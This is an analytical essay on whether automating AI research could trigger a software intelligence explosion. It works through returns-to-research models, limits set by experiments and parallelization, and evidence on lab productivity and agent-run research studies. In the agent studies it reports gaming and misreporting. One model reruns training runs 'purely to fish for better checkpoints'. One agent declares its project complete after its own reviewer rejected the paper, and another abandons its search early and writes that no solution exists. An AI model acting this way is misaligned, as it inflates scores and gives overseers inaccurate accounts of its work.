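Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the contest with a toy example. A laboratory's chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough progress to double the number of researchers the chips can run. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doubling takes:

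| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed, if the number triples each time | Months | Papers needed, if the number grows 1.5-fold | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers needed for each doubling triples every time, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress gradually dies out. If it grows only 1.5-fold, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit within the first eight months. Real software would hit some physical limit before then.

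Economists summarize the contest in one number, *r*, the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. A doubling of software here means any improvement as useful as running twice as many researchers on the same chips. The time for each doubling follows from *r*:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The pace rises if *r* is above 1, that is, if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the effective supply of researchers. In the example, *r* is 0.63 if the number of papers triples and 1.7 if it grows 1.5-fold.

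Software can improve quickly even if progress eventually slows. If the first doubling takes 30 days and *r* is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in ten months before the slowdown becomes severe. If *r* is 3, the first five doublings take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that, if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

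### How experiments tighten the condition

Experiments are the most obvious thing that could get in the way. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, includes them in its growth equation:

growth rate of software = constant × (*L*^*α* × *C*^(1−*α*))^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*)

*S* is the level of software, *L* is cognitive labor and *C* is computing power for experiments. The weight *α* measures how much cognitive labor matters relative to experiments. The exponent *λ* is below 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

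Once AI does all the research, labor grows in proportion to software, so *S* can replace *L*. With *C* fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(*λα* − *β*). It rises over time if *λα* is greater than *β*, and the returns are

*r* = *λα*/*β*

Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.6 for *λ*, 0.5 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, which gives an *r* of 1.2. An *α* of 0.5 gives experiments half the weight in research. If research needed no experiments, *α* would be 1 and *r* would double to 2.4.

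This equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. At lower values, the weight of thinking shrinks as thinking becomes plentiful, and *r* shrinks with it. The table starts from the same median values and applies the constant-elasticity function:

| AI labor, relative to the start | *r* at an elasticity of 1 | *r* at 0.83 | *r* at about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
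| 100 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 900 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 0.83, acceleration stops once labor has grown 5.4-fold. If it is 0.7, acceleration stops after 2.3-fold growth. If labor and compute have equal weight today, a company with 900 times its usual labor would start far past the point where acceleration stops. Its research would still go several times faster than now, but it would be slowing down.

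Better algorithms could relieve the shortage by reducing the computing that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing a test needs, the same chips can run twice as many. If the number of experiments the chips could run grew as fast as AI labor, neither input would become scarce and the elasticity would stop mattering. But better algorithms don't help much if research needs near-frontier experiments. A laboratory would use the new method to train a better model with the same computing, and a test close to that model's size would need as much computing as before.

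### Forethought's estimates

Eth and Davidson used past human research to estimate *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research. For image recognition, they estimated about 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other fields range from 0.8 in computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Allowing for gains that these figures miss, they guessed that *r* for AI software is between 1 and 4. They then halved those numbers, to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power grew every year while the past gains were made.

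Davidson and Houlden made the adjustments one at a time:

| Step | Median *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Add the value of greater capability, as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Allow for no growth in computing for experiments | 3 |
| Allow for no larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy gains that researchers will already have made | 1.2 |

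Most of these steps are judgment calls, and if the final figure were 20% lower, progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Forethought acknowledges this uncertainty by giving a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

The step from 4 to 3 looks too small. Suppose thinking and experiments have equal weight, and laboratories' staff recently grew 2.4-fold a year while their computing grew threefold. Thinking then accounted for only 44% of the growth in research effort:

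0.5 × ln 2.4 / (0.5 × ln 2.4 + 0.5 × ln 3) ≈ 0.44

Holding computing fixed would cut the returns by 56%, rather than the 25% Davidson and Houlden use. If the later steps scale in proportion, the final figure would be about 0.7. Davidson and Houlden justify their smaller cut by noting that the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't grown, so past progress can't have come from running more of them. That is fair, but it assumes that near-frontier experiments are the ones that matter, which is also the main reason to expect a low elasticity.

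Turning *r* into a forecast also requires a starting speed and a stopping point. For the starting speed, the model uses the company from Forethought's interviews, with thirty copies of each employee thinking thirty times as fast. In the growth equation, thinking thirty times as fast multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having thirty times as many researchers multiplies it by 30^0.3, or 2.8, which is less because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Together, these make progress about 15 times as fast, but Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8, within a range of 2 to 32.

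To estimate where progress would stop, they compared AI training with human learning. They guessed that training the first fully automated researchers will take between a hundred and a million times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. They then added a further factor of ten thousand to ten billion for possible improvements on the brain, such as better-chosen lessons and more direct communication between minds. Together, these leave room for 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, a figure they describe as massively uncertain.

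In their simulations, at least three years of normal AI progress fit into one year 57% of the time, and at least ten years 18% of the time. Little of this depends on an explosion. At the median values, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before, so software would have to double about twenty times before the pace doubled. The initial jump alone would produce eight years of software progress in a year, which equals four years of overall progress because the model assumes that software accounts for half of normal AI progress. The three-year result therefore depends mostly on how much 900 times the labor would initially speed up research, the question that divided Forethought's interviewees.

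Accounting for training time changes these results very little. Forethought points out that a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. A thirtyfold gain could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. When Davidson and Houlden required training time to halve each time the pace of progress doubled, the chance of three years of progress in one year stayed almost the same. This makes sense when the pace rises so slowly. In a much faster acceleration, the minimum time for each serial training step would matter more.

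### Could better judgment drive the loop by itself?

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives more weight to the limit on experiments. It divides the future into three stages, in which AI first takes over all the coding, then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improves itself without human help. Better coding helps less with each stage because faster coders soon have to wait for chips.

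In this model, the fastest explosions come from "research taste", the skill of deciding what to test and learning from the result. Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments a month, its next advance takes all of them, and the advance after that is 1.5 times as hard. If the first advance improves the taste of the laboratory's AI researchers so that they learn twice as much from each experiment, the second takes 750 experiments, or about three weeks. If they learn only 1.2 times as much, it takes 1,250 experiments and more than five weeks. Taste can therefore sustain an explosion without more experiments per month, as long as it improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

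With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its authors, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. His own estimates are 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thinks laboratories with abundant labor would move to research that needs fewer experiments. Even the unadjusted odds allow for growth in the laboratory's computing, so they would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

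The group has brought forward its forecasts of when the process will start. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

The model's weakness is its complexity. It has 33 parameters, and its developers say many of the values are intuitive guesses. The fastest outcomes depend on how quickly AI's research taste improves, and there is little data on that. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers 50% of the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This suggests that taste is improving, but it doesn't measure how much more a laboratory learns from each experiment, which the 33-parameter model requires. METR's *A simpler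 AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only eight parameters and leaves out superhuman taste. Its median date for automating over 99% of AI research is late 2032, and most of its simulations show research output growing 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. It assumes that computing keeps growing at current rates, so it can't show what would happen on fixed chips. But it suggests that AI could become extremely powerful within a decade without an explosion driven by taste.

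### How many researchers can work at once?

Forethought's equation accounts for duplicated work, but it sets no limit on how many researchers can be useful. If we ignore experiments and set *λ* at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers would multiply progress by 63, and a million times as many by about 4,000. Philip Trammell rejects this assumption. In his example, a factory that makes robots will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers work on it, because someone has to find the improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

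Trammell therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that helps researchers divide their work, carry it out at the same time and combine the results:

useful research effort = the smaller of (research inputs, what parallelization technology can absorb)

If only a thousand times as many researchers can work productively with today's tools, the multiplier stays at 63 even when the chips can run a million times as many.

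One proposed limit on the speed of AI progress is the serial depth of experiments, meaning the number of steps that must run one after another. Extra chips can't reduce that number. Faster chips could finish each step sooner, but with a fixed stock of chips, the improvement would have to come from algorithms that need fewer steps.

The other source is coordination among AI researchers. A million of them are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and spread out over the promising directions. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number who can usefully work together, because AI copies should be easier to coordinate than people. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an early example of a coordination tool. Increasing the number further would take more research, which is subject to the same limits.

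What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, without continuing acceleration.

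In Trammell's model, an *r* above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. Past data can't show which case applies. He thinks research has usually had too few researchers to reach the limit, so the limit would have had little effect on the data.

Trammell proposes an experiment to find the group size at which extra AI agents mostly repeat one another's work. Experimenters would give larger and larger groups the same problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. They could then give the agents better coordination tools and see how much that size changes. Keeping the time fixed and starting every group from the same point would help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem. But NanoGPT is quick to train, so the test would reveal more about coordination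 than about how many steps must happen one after another in large experiments.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop from recent data. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In their model, progress accelerates on its own if

return to research × research effort gained per point × points gained per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

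For the first factor, they assume that both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs triple each year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. The last factor is about 6.5, because scores have risen by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing. This leaves

1 × effort gained per point × 6.5 > 1

so each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. The reasoning behind the number is simple. One more point takes roughly 15% better algorithms, and with a return of 1, those take 15% more research. The loop sustains itself only if the improved AI supplies that much extra research.

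One estimate of the actual figure compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. By this estimate, the feedback loop had a bit more than half the strength needed to keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. To reach that threshold over the same 16 points, staff would have had to become almost twelve times as productive.

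Even 9% per point is probably too high for the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues think people overstate how much AI helps them, and the reported gain applies only to human labor. If labor had a weight of one-third in research and experiments had two-thirds, a fourfold gain in labor would raise research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

However, an average can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

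The threshold is uncertain too. They cite a newer estimate from Epoch AI that algorithms, counting every kind of improvement, get ten times as efficient each year. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and estimates of that range from threefold to tenfold a year.

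Crossing the threshold might also produce only a brief acceleration, because AI is likely to improve some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each using half the computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls by just under half, and improving that part further would save almost nothing more. Amdahl's law therefore limits the gain from better algorithms, just as it limits the gain from faster thinking.

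### Why another estimate comes out near even

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. An intelligence explosion needs both, because if only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labor has to spread over more tasks.

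The two kinds of progress have separate returns, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

He measures capability by the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to METR's measurements. Under his assumptions about how research time is divided between short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Counting only the part of this trend that comes from better software, he gets returns of 3.45.

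Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only efficiency fell short. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. An explosion happened in none of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the draws in the fifth with the fastest.

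His result is compatible with the 9% estimate because the loop could be too weak now and become strong enough later. Both calculations start from nearly the same return to research (1 and 1.07). Cunningham and colleagues multiply it by the help that AI gives researchers now, which is about half of what the loop needs. Tadepalli considers the long run, as AI takes over nearly all the tasks and the supply of research labor grows in step with AI efficiency.

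Tadepalli counts only the computing that runs AI researchers. He leaves out computing for experiments and training, and says so clearly. A rough correction can use the earlier split, in which thinking accounted for 44% of the past growth in research effort:

efficiency returns = 1.07 × 0.44 ≈ 0.47

capability returns = 3.45 × 0.44 ≈ 1.5

With equal weights, efficiency would have to improve about sevenfold a year to reach the threshold, and only about 3% of Tadepalli's distribution lies above that rate. The equal weights are a guess, but the central estimate is so close to 1 that it would stay above 1 only if experiments had less than about 5% of the weight. If better algorithms also reduced the compute needed for experiments at the same rate, the efficiency returns would recover only to about 0.64. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so no rate of efficiency progress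 could sustain an explosion forever.

The correction may be too large, because Tadepalli's data measure the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance and omit the gains from AI becoming better than any human at choosing experiments. Davidson and Houlden doubled their estimate of *r* to account for greater capability, and the same doubling here would bring the efficiency returns back to about 0.94.

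## Has AI assistance sped up AI research so far?

How strong the feedback loop is today depends on how much AI already helps the people who build it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on this, but the figures measure different things:

| Laboratory | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 times as much code merged per engineer per day as in 2024 | Code written |
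| Anthropic | About 4 times as much output | Employees' own estimate of work done |
| Anthropic | 76% success in the most open-ended coding sessions | Tasks finished |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday | Time that agents spend running |
| OpenAI | Record number of experiments per researcher | Experiments run |

None of them measures progress in models. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's report, say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. The fourfold figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Favaro and Clark think the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers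 can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, but another Claude model judged the results. Some of the finished work was also work that people would not have done themselves. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic didn't save that time because nobody would have made the fixes by hand.

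At OpenAI, agents' total running time passed the staff's total working time only in June 2026. By mid-August it was 3.1 times as long, though it can include failed attempts. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. The Decoder reports that token output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, but token output, like running time, measures how much AI is used rather than what it achieves.

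The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress, but OpenAI's computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these figures.

An episode in August suggests that chips were already limiting OpenAI's research. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers used the freed chips for training and experiments on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other work ready to run, though it is unknown how useful that work was compared with the Astra work.

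### Can agents do a whole research project?

Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on a strong existing method without internet access. Epoch AI then compared each model's gain over the existing method with SDPO's gain.

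On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results at similar wall-clock times and counted only changes within the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Ideas were one limit, since neither model found a useful new mechanism. Both models also showed poor judgment when progress stalled, repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Execution was a problem too. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5.1 fully matched the SDPO paper's result, though both had probably seen the paper in training, and Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing SDPO after several failed experiments.

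A shortage of computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. At $2 an hour, 3,000 GPU-hours cost $6,000, which is very little for a leading laboratory. The models also used some of those hours on reruns that produced no new information, and would probably have wasted part of a larger allocation the same way.

The human benchmark was demanding, because SDPO is a published success and many human projects of similar size produce nothing worth publishing. A score of 15% therefore doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a typical researcher.

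In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set a looser task. They took research questions from two papers that were still unpublished and gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to write a paper on each. One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that analyzes tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

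The agents did all the engineering, including debugging and managing GPUs. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both finished papers. When experiments refuted a hypothesis, the agents narrowed their claims instead of finding a new approach. In the alarm project, the agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left but never tried another, and wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist.

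Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper. In a repeat of the alarm project, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 token budget in just over two days. It spent most of it trying different hypotheses and had too little left to test the best one properly.

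Kirgis and colleagues conclude that more time would have produced longer papers with the same flaws. That is convincing for these agents, because the reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments, not their number. But the study covers only two projects, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in Epoch AI's test, they may help explain Fable 5's 2%.

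These results are compatible with the signs of a chip shortage at OpenAI. An agent working alone runs out of good experiments before it runs out of computing power. At a laboratory, people direct the research and agents write the code, so more good experiments are ready than the chips can run.

### How well do models choose experiments?

In one comparison, Claude chose a better next step than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time. This result makes the models look better than they are, because Anthropic had picked 129 moments at which the researcher was about to take a detour. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

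*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results. A separate coding agent ran the experiments on one H100 for up to 40 GPU-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 experts work the same way on the same eight tasks and kept the best human attempt at each. They measured how much computing each model needed to reach a given score. A model that needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

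The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. If a multiplier of 2.3 held for a laboratory's own experiments, the six days of computation in the ten-day research cycle would fall to 2.6 days. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

Final scores have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no significant change of pace. The two trends can differ because scores level off during a run. Suppose an expert scores 80 after 20 GPU-hours and 100 after 40. A model that is always 20 points ahead reaches 100 in half the time, but its final score is only 20% higher.

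The tasks also suit models because each has a quick, reliable score, which frontier research rarely offers. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for ideas new to the literature and found none. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so 40 GPU-hours on a set problem may not be enough to produce a new idea.

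One of their comparisons, which bears on whether thinking can replace computing, made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran instead of sitting idle. It began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early, and it read more widely. It got about 1.4 times as much from each GPU-hour, but the total cost was 53% higher. The 95% range for that multiplier, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. But the multiplier also rose across the lower thinking settings, so there is probably some real effect.

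### What do more attempts achieve?

AI agents do best on tasks where experiments are cheap and have a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't mean real training runs can go 52 times faster.

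In another Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week, but the agents worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times as long as two people work in a week. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

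Public tests on nanoGPT, the small language model that Trammell proposed for his experiment, give a better idea of how much extra attempts help. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports on two agents that spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of training steps the model needs to reach a target loss. They made about 10,000 runs, averaging 1.4 GPU-hours each. The better agent reached 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

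The company later tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on eight GPUs for up to eight days or so, as Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes. Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a summary of the test, gives a starting point of 3,290 steps and a claimed human record of 2,600. The table below shows how much of that gap some of the models closed, calculated from the step counts in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

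| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the best result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |

All five models kept improving after the first day, but more slowly. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the following week or so, at about an eighth of the first-day rate. The choice of model mattered more than running time. Sol ran for twice as long as Opus 5 and still finished behind it. The table lists only each model's best result, so luck plays some part. The leading models mostly rediscovered known techniques.

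Fable 5 used extra resources less well in *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well agents could work out a hidden judge's preferences with different numbers of scored attempts. Models generally did better with more feedback, though they didn't use all of it. Fable 5 led on small budgets, but the largest budget didn't improve its result, and it ended at about the level of the older Opus 4.6. The test limited feedback rather than chips, but laboratories also buy computing to get feedback on their ideas.

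### Why faster coding adds few releases

Software companies have used coding agents for as long as AI laboratories have, and they count their finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

Much of a gain in coding can disappear before a release. Developers may write more code for the same feature or start projects that they never finish. Someone still has to review and test the code and decide whether to ship it. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the whole process only 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's formula implies that coding took up about 36% of the original time. With the same share, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would make its work only about 1.5 times as fast. The true share could be higher, because the 2.8 figure comes from a 180% increase, the top of the range for coding activity.

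The final gain could be smaller or larger in AI research than in ordinary software development. Unlike most software teams, AI researchers may have to wait weeks for a computation and compete for scarce GPUs, so a laboratory could lose even more of the gain. But a count of releases doesn't measure how valuable each one is. An idea that halves the cost of training is worth more than hundreds of routine changes, and agents might help researchers find it sooner without increasing the number of models they release.

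### Has the frontier moved faster since coding agents arrived?

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic's Jack Clark, gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The horizon therefore doubled about every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every 3.8 months between o1 and GPT-5.2. This agrees with Anthropic's statement that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four.

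The change is harder to connect with coding agents. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025, when Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's merged code. The horizon of Anthropic's models rose more than 20-fold in the year before that release, from 4 minutes to an hour and a half, and eightfold in the year after, to 12 hours. The earlier jump was partly catching up, since Claude 3 Opus did no better in March 2024 than GPT-4 had a year before. But the faster progress seems to have started before agents did much of the work, at about the time laboratories began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

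The time-horizon measure also became unreliable just as agents took over more of the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Mythos Preview's horizon was already at least 16 hours by the spring of 2026. In June, METR (2026) didn't consider any of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. TasteVal covers later models, but only one of its two measures shows that progress has sped up.

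Any effect on released models would also take time to appear. A model that came out in the spring of 2026 relied on research from 2025, when agents did much less. If agents sped up research at OpenAI this summer, the results would begin to show in models released around the end of the year.

Meanwhile, laboratories' computing has grown very fast. By OpenAI's figures, its computing capacity, measured in gigawatts of power, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. The computing used for reinforcement learning could grow even faster because it started from a small base. Either increase could have sped up progress even if researchers had worked no faster. A laboratory could test this by training a model with its 2024 methods and its 2026 computing budget, then comparing it with a current model. The difference would show how much improved methods had contributed, but not how much of that contribution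 came from agents, because having more chips also let researchers run more of the experiments that produced those methods.
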